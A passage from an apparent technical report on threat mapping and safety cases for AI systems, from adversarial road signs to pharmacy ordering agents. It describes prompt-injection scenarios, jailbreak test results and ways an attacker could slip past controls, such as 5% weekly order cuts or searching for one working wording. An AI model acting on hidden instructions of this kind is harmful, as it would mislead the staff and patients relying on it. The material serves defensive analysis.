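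The timing of the misses also matters. In one simulated run, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds led to a collision at 6 metres per second. A single 2.39-second interruption at the worst moment led to a collision at the same speed. The limit of 19 frames already assumes the worst timing, so it applies whether an attacker or chance causes the misses. It would probably be lower in a real car, because the calculation assumes perfect measurements of distance and speed and no delay in reacting.

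The next step in MoSAFE is harder to apply to attacks. Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose estimating from test recordings how often a detector exceeds the limit. Recordings can show how often fog causes 19 misses, but not how often someone will design a pattern that causes them.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) has a similar limitation. It uses a fault tree to trace a collision in an automated car park back to conditions such as fog, rain and poor lighting, and sets measurable limits for each. The car then checks these conditions as it drives and estimates how reliable its detector is. The fault tree does not include attacks, so an adversarial pattern could hide a pedestrian from the detector on a clear afternoon while every measured condition stayed within its limits.

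### Agents that use tools

STPA is also useful for language-model agents, because several tool calls that each work correctly can together produce a harmful result. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that can list calendar events, change them and send emails. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and sends the user's colleagues an email that reveals the reason.

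To find such problems in advance, Doshi and colleagues first list the people whom the agent affects and what each of them values. They then turn each value into a possible loss, such as a leak of private information for a user who values privacy, or a late message for colleagues who value prompt notice. Next, they ask which of the agent's actions could cause each loss, and write rules that a program can check. Under these rules, the calendar agent must not send anyone an email containing information that should be kept private from them, and it must email everyone invited to an event after changing it.

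A program outside the agent would check every tool call before it runs. It could allow the call, block it, ask the user, or require another call to follow it. It would treat mistakes and attacks the same way. If a hidden instruction in a meeting invitation told the agent to email the user's medical appointments to a stranger, the program's rule on private information would apply whether or not anyone detected the prompt injection.

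Doshi and colleagues tested the rules on a formal model of the agent, not a working one, using software that tries every sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, the software quickly found a sequence that leaked private data. Adding the rules left no such sequence within that length, and the agent could still move meetings and notify people. The protection depends on correct labels, because a tool that marked a medical appointment as public would defeat the rule. Doshi and colleagues suggest that companies use only tools from suppliers they trust, or require someone to certify the labels.

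Rules can also conflict. For example, a strict policy could block all emails after the agent has listed the user's events. Applied literally, this would prevent the leak but also stop the agent from telling people that a meeting had moved, since it has to list the events to find a clash.

Analysts now use language models to help carry out STPA, which gives attackers another target. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to one such tool. One hazard it identifies is that someone tampers with the system description to steer the analysis. For example, a supplier could hide an instruction in a component's manual telling the model to leave out a known fault.

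### The vehicle standards

Carmakers divide this work between several international standards. An altered stop sign has some connection with all four of the main ones:

| Standard | Subject | The altered stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions, where a part departs from its specified behaviour | The camera and computer work as specified |
| ISO 21448 | Functions that are unsafe because their specification or performance is inadequate | The detector cannot recognise a sign with an unusual appearance |
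| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity | Somebody altered the sign on purpose, but did not break into the car |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | The detector is a learned model, so its training and testing matter |

The sign falls mainly between ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434. If graffiti or peeling paint hid the sign from the detector, the case would clearly belong under ISO 21448, and engineers could estimate how often signs look like that. If somebody designed the pattern to fool the detector, the estimate would depend on that person's aims and skills, which a security team would need to assess. But a security team that focuses on the car's networks and software might never look at road signs. The safety and security teams could each assume that the other was dealing with the problem, so the mapping should name one person responsible for it.

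Engineers using ISO 26262 rate a hazard by its severity, how well people could control the situation, and exposure, which is how often the car will be in conditions where the hazard could cause harm. Czarnecki and Kuwajima use the same ratings for ISO 21448. An exposure rating based on ordinary driving could be too low for an attack, because the attacker can choose to strike at a busy junction.

### Joint or separate analysis

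The reason to analyse safety and security together is that each can undermine the other. Kolb and colleagues give the example of a locked door, which keeps burglars out but can trap people in a fire. A safety team working alone would want the door unlocked, while a security team would want it locked. A lock that opens when the fire alarm sounds seems to satisfy both, but a burglar could open it by setting off the alarm. A joint analysis is more likely to catch this because the fault tree for the fire and the attack tree for the burglary would include the same lock.

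There are also good reasons to keep safety and security analyses separate. Pekaric and colleagues argue that safety experts can draw fault trees and security experts can draw attack trees much more easily than anyone can draw a large combined tree. Schmittner and colleagues add that security measures go out of date much faster than safety measures, so a joint analysis would need frequent revision even if the hazards had not changed. In *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (2022), Dantas and Nigam describe a common arrangement in which engineers carry out a safety analysis and a security analysis of the same vehicle function and use them to set safety and security goals.

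The strongest objection to a joint analysis is that an average rate can describe random faults but may not describe attacks. Suppose a random fault affects one car in a million each day. In a fleet of 100,000 cars, that is about one car every ten days. A security flaw in the software that all the cars share might cause no trouble for years, then affect the whole fleet in a day after somebody publishes a way to exploit it. An average daily rate would describe neither period. Attackers also respond to defences, so blocking one attack may lead them to try another, which does not usually happen when a random fault is fixed.

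Researchers disagree about whether a single calculation can cover both attacks and faults. Pekaric and colleagues cite work by Nai Fovino and others, who concluded that analysts can calculate the probability of an attack exactly as they would for a fault. Other researchers argue that no single measure can fully represent both. Pekaric and colleagues combine the two, but use the results only to compare designs, not to predict how often accidents will happen.

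The objection is a good reason not to merge the numbers, but the teams can still share a diagram. Steiner and Liggesmeyer put faults and attacks in one tree and gave them separate ratings. Two teams could also share a list of hazards and a control structure, and meet whenever either wants to change a control that the other relies on. In the door example, the security team would then hear about the alarm release before anyone installed it.

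Researchers have not yet shown that joint analysis finds more hazards than two well-coordinated analyses. Kolb and colleagues found no large case studies of joint analysis, although many exist for safety and security separately. None of the 14 approaches they examined introduced a new way to represent how safety and security affect each other. Most combined older methods, so a team that draws a joint tree still has to look for conflicts itself, like the one over the door.

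## How far can documentation support a mapping?

Analysts can rarely inspect every part of a system, so they base much of a mapping on documents. The hospital pharmacy described earlier, for example, runs its own ordering agent but uses a language model that another company runs. The pharmacy's staff know the model mainly through what that company publishes.

### What each document contributes

Seven kinds of document are especially useful:

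| Document | What it usually shows | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture diagram | Components, data flows and sometimes trust boundaries | Development tools, training data, and changes since somebody drew it |
| Model card | One model's version, intended uses, test results and known limits | The application around the model |
| System card | A model's safeguards, and tests of how it behaves, often as an agent with tools | How a particular customer has connected it |
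| Dataset description | Where data came from, who labelled them and how | Who could have changed them since |
| AI bill of materials | Names, versions and suppliers of models, datasets and code libraries | How the parts connect, and what an attack on one would do |
| Tool description | What a tool does and what inputs it accepts | What the tool's login actually permits |
| System security plan | The system's boundary, who is responsible for it, and its security controls | Whether the controls work against attacks on AI |

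One row of a mapping may need several of these documents. Suppose researchers find malicious code in version 1.4 of a library that reads PDF files. The pharmacy's bill of materials shows that the agent uses that version. The architecture diagram shows that the agent reads suppliers' price lists, so the code would run whenever one arrives. The security plan shows whether the agent's computer can send data to the internet.

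In an experiment by Mbaka and others, written descriptions of a system and its threats sometimes helped more than data-flow diagrams in checking whether a STRIDE analysis was complete (cited in Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026, *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*).

The test results in model and system cards apply only to the setup the developer tested. Baek and colleagues found that studies of agents differ greatly in what they assume about the attacker and the kind of agent they attack. If a system card reports that 2% of prompt injections succeeded, the pharmacy can't copy that figure into its residual risk column without checking that the tested agent had similar tools and that the attackers had similar access.

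Some kinds of attack may have no published results. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) sorted attacks from 932 papers into 507 types and compared them with six benchmarks (standard sets of tests). None covered any of the 27 types that disrupt a service or the 33 that involve a model's internal workings. A developer who ran only these benchmarks would have no results for those parts of a mapping.

Tool descriptions are unusual documentation because the program also puts them in the model's prompt, to specify which tools the model can call. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that someone who can change a tool's description can therefore add text to the model's input. A mapping should use each description as a source of information and also list it as a possible entry point for prompt injection.

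### One supplier's documents

In *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems*, a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, Karagjaur (2025) compared a threat model with the public documents and code for Mistral Small 3.1, a language model that anyone can download and run. The documents covered the model file, the code that accepts requests, the hardware and software needed to run the model, and tools for fine-tuning it. But Karagjaur found no description of the system Mistral used to train it.

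If the pharmacy used this model, the documents would help with two rows of its mapping as follows:

| Column | Hidden instruction in a shortage notice | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | A request can contain messages and tool definitions, but the hospital must add the inbox | Unknown, because the training system is undocumented |
| Affected part | The model, with its version | The model, with its version |
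| Assumed attacker | The hospital must decide | The hospital must decide |
| Consequence | The hospital must work this out | The hospital must work this out |
| Security control | An optional safety prompt, a moderation service and monitoring tools | Monitoring of fine-tuning, but not of the original training |
| Residual risk | The hospital must test this | Unknown |

The documents fill five of the twelve cells, two of them only partly. A system card for a model that runs only on its developer's computers would usually fill different ones. It might give test results for prompt injection, which would help in assessing residual risk, but it would contain little or no code.

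A cell filled in from documentation can still mislead, because documents can correctly show that a control exists without showing how well it works. Karagjaur initially rated jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training, as less applicable to this model because Mistral offers countermeasures. One is a safety prompt placed before the user's messages, but it made little difference in a test with 73 jailbreak prompts. Without it, 57 (78%) produced harmful output, and with it, 51 (70%) did. With so few prompts, chance could account for much of the difference.

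Karagjaur treated threats to the training system as inapplicable because nothing in the documents fully matched that system. But Mistral must have trained the model somewhere, and an attacker could have interfered. The analyst should record such a threat as "unknown" and note what they asked the supplier and when.

### What to record for other readers

A mapping is itself a document that other people need to be able to check. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), two teams in the car industry used different versions of STRIDE, and one recorded 27 threats and the other 13. Reviewers found no incorrect threats in either list but could not judge 15 of the 27, because the team had not described an attack scenario or a vulnerability. That left 12 usable threats from the longer list and 13 from the shorter one.

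For the hidden instruction in a shortage notice, the pharmacy could add a record like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Agent program 3.2, the exact model version, and the architecture diagram of 4 May |
| Attacker | Someone who controls a supplier's mailbox but has no hospital password |
| Rejected threat | The attacker uses the inbox to edit the stock database. Rejected because the inbox server cannot connect to the database |
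| Evidence | 200 test notices with hidden instructions, the agent's settings and the results |
| Owner | The pharmacy's systems manager |
| Next review | When anyone changes the model, the inbox or the ordering tool |

Recording why a threat was rejected is important because the reason may stop being true. If an engineer later connects the inbox server to the stock database, a colleague can find the entry and reopen it. Without the entry, nobody would know that the team had relied on the two being separate.

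The record should include the number of tests because it limits what the result can show. If none of the 200 notices succeeded, the true success rate for similar notices could still be as high as about 1.5%. A common approximation puts the upper limit at 3/n, with 95% confidence, after n tests without a success. An attacker who writes a new kind of notice might succeed more often.

Records can also save work. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues note that assumptions about a bought component depend on how the supplier made it, so a company can reuse them in every product that contains the component. The company should first check that the reasons for the assumptions still hold, which is easier than starting again. The same assumption may still affect safety differently in different products.

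A named owner makes this checking more likely. When Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues asked software developers what would help them adopt threat modelling, the developers mentioned clear ownership, templates, and a link to their existing ticketing system.

### The EU AI Act

Article 11 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to prepare technical documentation before putting it on the market, and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents. Several of them would help with a mapping:

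- the system's version, and the outside hardware and software with which it interacts
- the architecture, including how software components feed into one another
- models and tools from other companies, and how the provider used or modified them
- the origin of the training data, and how people selected and labelled them
- test reports, dated and signed by those responsible
- cybersecurity measures
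- the system for managing risks

Annex IV does not require a table of threats and components or a list of rejected threats. Another article requires measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality. A provider could use a mapping to show where each measure applies, but could also describe the measures in general terms.

The technical documentation is for regulators and the bodies that assess products. Customers receive instructions for use, which must cover the system's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but need not include the full architecture. A hospital that bought a high-risk system might therefore have to ask for the information it needs for a mapping.

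The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, in many cases from August 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU product safety law already regulates. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, also says that the Act will take full effect in 2028.

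Article 11 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to a self-driving car, because the Act leaves cars mostly to the EU's separate rules on vehicle approval. An agent that pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 11 would not cover it either. However, since August 2025 the Act has required suppliers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limits. Most free, open-source models are exempt.

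### Errors, age and tampering

A document may be wrong from the start or become wrong later. The person who drew the pharmacy's diagram may not have known that engineers can log in to the ordering tool from home. A supplier may also update a model while the pharmacy's mapping still refers to tests of the old version.

Small doubts add up when a mapping relies on many documents. If it depends on ten independent statements, each with a 95% chance of still being true, the chance that all ten are still true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

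Attackers may tamper with documentation. Someone who had planted a malicious library in a system could delete its entry from the software bill of materials, so that a search for affected systems would miss that system. A digital signature would reveal the change if the attacker could not sign the new version, but it would not show that the original document was accurate.

The best way to check the documentation is to compare it with the running system. An engineer can list the libraries on the agent's computer, record which other computers it contacts, and try to cancel an order with the ordering tool's login. These checks are harder for a model that runs on a supplier's computers.

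### How far readers agree

Two people can read the same accurate document and fill in a mapping differently. The taxonomy of attacks on vehicles by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues gives a rare measure of how often this happens. At least two assessors classified each paper on a shared spreadsheet with 228 filled cells. They had major disagreements over about 20 cells (9%), usually about which category to choose, and minor disagreements over about 80 (35%), usually about how to word a category.

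The assessors disagreed most about how much the attacker knew. They found this category hard to interpret, and some papers did not state the information directly. The next most common disagreements were about how specific the attack and the error were, and what object the attacker had targeted. The assessors settled about eight disagreements at each of 12 weekly meetings and clarified the definitions as they went. They could still agree on a wrong answer, as they did when they misclassified the SysAdv attack on stop signs.

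High agreement can also mean little if one answer is very common. Suppose nine papers in ten describe evasion attacks and the rest describe poisoning. Two assessors who guessed at random in those proportions would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of papers. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the assessors actually agreed on 91% of papers, kappa would be 0.09/0.18 = 0.5, halfway between guessing and perfect agreement.

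Results also vary with the people who take part. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared teams of master's students who analysed a system element by element with teams who analysed it interaction by interaction. The interaction teams were more productive and more precise, whereas the original experiment found the opposite. Risk scores may be no more repeatable. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that their scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgement, and they plan a study with several assessors.

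A team can measure its consistency by having two people fill in the same sample of cells separately. If they disagree about what an attacker knows, the documents may lack that information, and the team can ask for it.

### Automated mapping

Software can apply the same rules every time and still use wrong or incomplete information. For example, the analysis engine that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues built for their asset-centric method automates only the last step, which compares attackers' capabilities with each attack's requirements. People still have to supply the information about both.

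If an analyst forgets that suppliers can add text to the pharmacy's prompts, the engine will rule out prompt injection every time. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues do not report how many real weaknesses the engine finds or how often its results match experts' judgments.

*ASTRIDE* automates more of the work. Several vision-language models, which take images and text, examine an architecture diagram and list threats to each component. A separate language model then combines their answers. The developers trained the vision-language models on two-thirds of about 1,200 computer-generated examples and kept the rest for validation and testing.

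The published evidence consists mainly of training curves and examples. Before the extra training, one model found only prompt injection in a sample diagram. Afterwards it also found poisoned context and unsafe tool use. The paper calls the platform accurate but reports no accuracy score for the test examples and doesn't compare the platform with another tool or a human analyst. The training curves show signs of overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. Even good results on generated diagrams would show only that the models had learned the labels, which wouldn't establish that they could find weaknesses in a real agent.

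In the Tartu thesis, Karagjaur compared the threat model's seven system assets with Mistral's documents by hand, scoring each asset 1 for a full match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none. Six assets scored 1 and the training system scored 0.5, giving an average of 6.5/7 ≈ 0.93.

This score measures the share of the threat model's assets that the documents cover, not the share of the real system's parts that the threat model covers, which matters more for finding threats. A threat model with "the computer" as its only asset would score a perfect 1. One of the seven assets is made up of three others, so the score counts some evidence twice. The jailbreak test is better evidence of a real weakness, but it covers only one of the thesis's 24 threats.

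*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) tested six tools based on language models on two systems that use biometric login, and compared the 56 resulting threat models with the work of novices and experts. The tools did poorly overall, especially at finding the threats that experts had found. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations on an easier task, sorting threats into the STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but not reliably enough to depend on.

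A model that disagrees with a human list of threats may still be right. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested three models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models were less reliable than experts, but they found some plausible threats that were missing from the list and that a simple comparison would count as errors.

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues independently compared three threat-modelling methods for AI on one company's system, which reads customers' emails and writes market reports. They checked the results against OWASP's ten risks for language-model applications, nine of which were relevant. One method covered three of the nine, and the other two covered four each. The method that covered three missed prompt injection, even though the system reads emails from outside the company. None of the methods covered supply chains or excessive agency.

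The system's developers preferred ThreatFinderAI, the only one of the three methods with its own software. However, only seven took part, and they judged the methods from a report without using them. The comparison also measures coverage of OWASP's list, so it cannot show whether the company's system had any of the listed weaknesses.

*ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from Amazon that reads a program's source code, draws attack trees and matches their steps to techniques in catalogues such as ATT&CK. Working from code avoids the problem of outdated diagrams, but the code would not show that the pharmacist approves orders in a hurry. A panel of language models judged only 29% of the tool's matches defensible, compared with 63% when a single request to a large language model did the whole job. The panel's members agreed well on the matches (kappa of 0.78), but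 similar models may make the same mistakes.

The most direct test of whether a tool finds real weaknesses is to use a system whose weaknesses are already known. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, did this with programs that their makers had deliberately filled with flaws. They compared their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which used GPT-5, with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool. Neither tool received the list of flaws. On a banking application with 63 known flaws, the results were:

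| Tool and information | Flaws covered |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 35 |
| ThreMoLIA with a data-flow diagram | 46 |
| ThreMoLIA with some project documents as well | 54 |
| ThreMoLIA with more project documents | 52 |
| The last two ThreMoLIA results combined | 58 |

The first set of extra documents helped ThreMoLIA cover eight more flaws, but adding more did not improve the result. Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws in the application's AI customer service, while the best ThreMoLIA results covered all ten.

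The two analyses missed 9 and 11 of the 63 flaws, including five that both missed. If their misses had been independent, we would expect only one or two shared misses (9 × 11 / 63 ≈ 1.6). Running the same tool again with more documents is therefore a weaker check than using a different method.

The test also did not penalise false alarms, so a tool that listed every possible threat would have scored 63 out of 63. Adamov and colleagues reasonably argue that a threat without a matching flaw can still be valid, because a design can face threats that its current code resists. But a team still has to read every threat on the list. GPT-5 may also have seen the applications during training, although Adamov and colleagues renamed them to reduce this risk.

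## How does a mapping support a safety case?

A safety case sets out the argument from the mapping's rows to the conclusion that the system is safe enough to use, so that other people can check it. The mapping alone does not establish that conclusion, even if it is accurate.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, where they were a response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Regulators set goals and let operators work out how to meet them, because detailed rules tend to fall behind new technology. This approach suits AI agents, since nobody could write a rule for every attack on them. But it also means the organisation that wants to use a system usually writes the argument for its safety.

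### Claims, arguments, evidence and context

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the agent cannot cancel orders". Evidence is something a reader can inspect, such as a test report or a settings file, and an argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim. The context is the information that defines what the claim is about. For example, "the agent is safe" has no definite meaning unless the context includes the version of the agent, the hospital where it is used, and the harms that count.

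Many engineers draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A rectangle contains a goal, which is GSN's word for a claim. Below it, a parallelogram contains a strategy, such as "argue over each threat in the mapping". Lines lead down from the strategy to smaller goals, and eventually to circles, which represent evidence. Rounded boxes at the side show context, and ovals show assumptions and justifications. A diamond under a goal means that part of the argument is unfinished.

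Inferring a larger claim from several smaller ones needs its own justification, which Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) call a side claim in their safety-argument templates for autonomous systems. Suppose an engineer divides the claim "attacks will not leave a ward short of medicine" into one claim for each row of the pharmacy's mapping. Proving all of them establishes the larger claim only if the rows include every attack that matters, so the side claim is that the mapping is complete enough.

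Habli and colleagues mark such steps in their GSN diagrams with a small black square, which points to a separate argument about confidence. The square next to the list of hazardous scenarios leads to an account of how people generated, reviewed and updated the list. A mapping needs a similar account.

### Bringing attacks into the argument

Safety engineers have historically concentrated on accidents. In the 2013 paper *Security-Informed Safety: If It's Not Secure, It's Not Safe*, Robin Bloomfield and two colleagues argued for considering attacks as well. A security-informed safety case treats attacks as possible causes of each hazard, alongside faults and mistakes. Backup parts and a long record without incidents count for less in such a case, because an attacker may disable a part and its backup at once or use a newly published weakness.

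*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a process for building the safety case for one learned component, such as a pedestrian detector. Its six stages cover the scope of the case, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and attacks can enter at several of them.

Under AMLAS, engineers should include a security requirement in the safety requirements only if it affects the safety of the component's output. The safety case would therefore cover protecting a detector from doctored training images, but usually not from theft. Engineers can use the consequence column of a mapping to help decide which requirements to include.

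The requirements must also cover robustness, which AMLAS defines as good performance on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data. Its examples are flooded roads and sensor failure. An adversarial pattern on a stop sign could count too, but the engineers would have to think of it, which a mapping would help them do.

At the deployment stage, engineers keep a log of erroneous inputs that the component might receive, including those caused by "adversarial behaviours". They must then show that the system would detect the resulting errors and respond acceptably. Rows from a mapping can go straight into this log.

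An example in AMLAS shows why the log should separate attacks from accidents. A pedestrian detector must be right in 80% of frames, and the car uses the majority result across several frames. With five frames and independent errors, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. But an adversarial pattern on a pedestrian's coat would appear in all five frames, so the errors would not be independent and the 94% figure would not apply.

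AMLAS covers only the learned component, and it explicitly assumes that the safety requirements for the whole system are correct. It focuses on models trained in advance on labelled examples, so it suits a car's detector better than a language-model agent.

Habli and colleagues, from the same group at the University of York, put AMLAS inside a larger structure called BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded). An ethical argument at the top deals with questions such as who benefits from the system and who bears the risk. This argument rests on safety arguments for each whole system, which rest on arguments for the AI models inside. AMLAS provides the pattern for models with one purpose, and a separate pattern covers general-purpose models.

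Attacks appear in the BIG argument mainly as tests of general-purpose models. Habli and colleagues cite an evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, by British and American government institutes. In that evaluation, jailbreaks could make the model help with potentially harmful requests despite its safeguards. Habli and colleagues point out that such safeguards are only one of several kinds of control a system needs. A mapping fits best in the argument for the whole system, which covers hazards, monitoring and human oversight. None of the four main arguments is specifically about security, although the paper ends with a call for closer links between safety and security assurance.

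The paper also gives a reason to be careful with security controls. In intensive care, nurses normally need a written prescription before giving a drug, but in an emergency a doctor may tell them to give it and then write the prescription afterwards. Software that required the prescription first could delay treatment. Similarly, if the pharmacy's checking program blocked every order far above usual demand, it might stop some attacks but also block an urgent order during an outbreak. The safety case should cover the harm that a control could cause.

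*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) reviews 112 studies and sorts the claims, arguments and evidence into types. Several types are useful for dealing with attacks. A "tool-use limited" claim states that an agent can call only approved tools, which an engineer can check by trying to call others. A barrier argument relies on several independent safeguards, so that one can prevent harm if another fails. Red-team results count as empirical evidence. The literature search left out some security research, so the list may lack arguments that security engineers use.

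Lee and colleagues also describe a government system in which a language model replaces one of two people who score bids for contracts. They tested it on 200 invented bids. The inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8% when one was the model and 3.0% when both were human, and they concluded that the new process was at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. But the difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a bid in 200. Agreement on ordinary bids also doesn't show what the model would do if a bidder hid an instruction in a document. A mapping would probably have included that threat, and a reviewer could then have asked for a test.

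### An argument from one row

In the pharmacy's first threat, a hidden instruction in a shortage notice makes the agent leave a medicine off its order. Suppose the hospital uses two security controls from the earlier table: the fixed program that checks each draft against stock levels and usual demand, and the screen that shows the pharmacist the actual order beside the usual one.

The top claim might be "hidden instructions in suppliers' documents will not leave a ward without a medicine more than once in 20 years". The context would give the versions of the agent and model, the date of the system diagram, and a definition of "without a medicine". The claim needs five subclaims:

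| Subclaim | What the mapping provides | What else the hospital needs |
|---|---|---|
| The parts list is adequate | The parts and data flows that the team considered | A comparison with the running system |
| The threats list is adequate | The threats, the catalogues searched, and reasons for rejecting other threats | A review by someone who did not write the list, and incident reports from elsewhere |
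| The security controls work | Where each control acts and what it should stop | Tests, and records of how staff use the controls |
| The controls do not share a weakness | The data and components that each control depends on | Tests that try to defeat both at once |
| The residual risk is acceptable | A description of what could still go wrong | Estimates of frequency and harm, and a decision by someone with authority |

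A single claim that "prompt injection is mitigated" would not show which of these the hospital had checked. The mapping gives the strongest evidence about the parts and the threats, though it cannot prove that either list is complete. It provides almost no evidence that the controls work.

The hospital can test the fixed program without writing any prompt injections. An engineer could take 100 past orders, remove one medicine from each, and count how many the program flags. The program never reads the shortage notices, so an attacker cannot influence it directly through their wording. The attacker can only try to make the agent write a draft that the program accepts.

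The analyst can find a shared weakness by looking up where each control gets its information. Suppose the program and the pharmacist's screen both use last week's order as the "usual" amount, and the program flags drafts more than 10% below it. An instruction that cuts each weekly order by 5% would never trigger a flag. After 13 weeks, the agent would be ordering about half the original amount (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51), and this would count as usual under both controls.

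Calculating usual demand from ward records would fix this. As stock fell, the expected order for the following week would grow, so the small cuts would no longer add up. Rarely used medicines would still be a problem. For example, usual demand for an antidote may be zero in most weeks, so the program wouldn't detect its absence from an order. The hospital could set a minimum stock level for each of these medicines.

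Somebody then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Lee and colleagues found that safety cases often claim that a system is no worse than an existing one without defining an acceptable threshold. To compare the agent with manual ordering, the hospital should record how many shortages manual ordering caused and how many more, if any, it would accept from the agent.

### What 300 trials can show

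Suppose testers send 300 notices with hidden instructions through the complete system, and none of them causes a wrong order. If each notice has the same probability p of succeeding and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The bound is therefore just under 1%, in line with the 3/n approximation given earlier. If the true rate were higher, 300 trials would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time.

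A rate of 1% may still be too high, since 100 independent attempts would give an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. To lower the upper bound to one in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 trials without a success.

The trials may also be less independent than they look. If the testers wrote ten notices and reworded each one 30 times, all 30 versions of a notice might succeed or fail together. The tests would then amount to ten independent trials, and the upper bound would be 26%. Lee and colleagues warn that statistical arguments are sensitive to the assumptions that trials are independent and that the rate does not change over time (stationarity).

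An attacker who adapts creates a more serious problem, because the bound applies only to notices like those the testers sampled. Suppose one in 500 possible wordings works. Testers who try 300 at random have a 55% chance of finding none. An attacker with access to a similar agent can keep trying until one works, which takes about 500 attempts on average, and then send only that wording to the hospital. If it works every time, the attacker's success rate is 100%, even though the average over all wordings is 0.2%.

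If s(x) is the chance that wording x succeeds, random tests estimate the average of s(x), while a patient attacker looks for its maximum. A larger random sample makes the estimate of the average more precise but may still miss the maximum.

The hospital can get better evidence by having a skilled team behave like attackers and change its approach after each failure. The team could report how long it worked, what access it had and what it achieved. A result such as "two specialists with a copy of the agent found no successful attack in ten days" is hard to convert into a probability, but it reflects the threat more realistically than a result from 300 fixed notices.

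Hawkins and colleagues require that developers not see the data that others will use to verify a model, because the developers might otherwise fix only those examples and leave the general weakness. For the same reason, the 300 notices should not include any that the pharmacy's developers already used to improve the agent.

### Defeaters and replies

A defeater is a reason to doubt part of a safety case. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the support for it. For example, a wrong order caused by a hidden instruction rebuts the claim that the controls work, while finding that the testers used an older version of the model undercuts the test evidence for that claim, which might still be true.

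Defeaters are easier to find if reviewers add "unless" to each claim. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) give the example of a drone that has enough charge to complete its flight, "unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated". They sorted published defeaters into seven categories, including logical fallacies, problems with the operating context and problems with the evidence. Their sample was small, with six safety arguments from ten papers, because organisations publish few safety cases.

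One fallacy on their list is arguing from ignorance, such as assuming that a battery is healthy because it has never had a fault. Someone using a mapping would make the same mistake by treating an attack as impossible because nobody has published one.

A reviewer might accept that the controls stop every listed attack but object that an attacker could use an unlisted one. The hospital can show which catalogues the team searched and ask a second team to work independently, but both teams might miss the same attack. The hospital can respond better by including some controls that do not depend on knowing the attack. For example, the pharmacy's program can flag a missing medicine whether the cause is a hidden instruction, a backdoor or a programming mistake. However, the program helps only with harms that the hospital has anticipated, and it would not detect an agent emailing patients' details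 to a supplier.

The argument might also fail if the mapping omits a component that can place orders. For example, an engineer might add a spreadsheet import that sends bulk orders to the ordering tool without going through the checking program. Updating the diagram would help, but people forget, so the hospital could instead make the ordering tool reject any order that the program has not checked. It could also compare suppliers' delivery notes with approved orders each week to find orders that bypassed the controls.

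Even if a mapping lists a security control for every threat, most of the attacks might still succeed. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) describes this problem in the use of MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. Security teams often colour a technique green if they have a detection rule labelled with its name, but an attacker can usually carry out a technique in several ways. For instance, an attacker can schedule a task on a Windows computer by using a PowerShell script, editing the system registry or running a built-in command, and a rule that detects one of these may miss the others.

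Feffer, who works at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, calls each distinct way of carrying out a technique an implementation. If a technique has eight known implementations and a team's rules detect two of them, the team's implementation coverage is 2/8. Another organisation could detect all eight and have the same green box for that technique on its coverage map.

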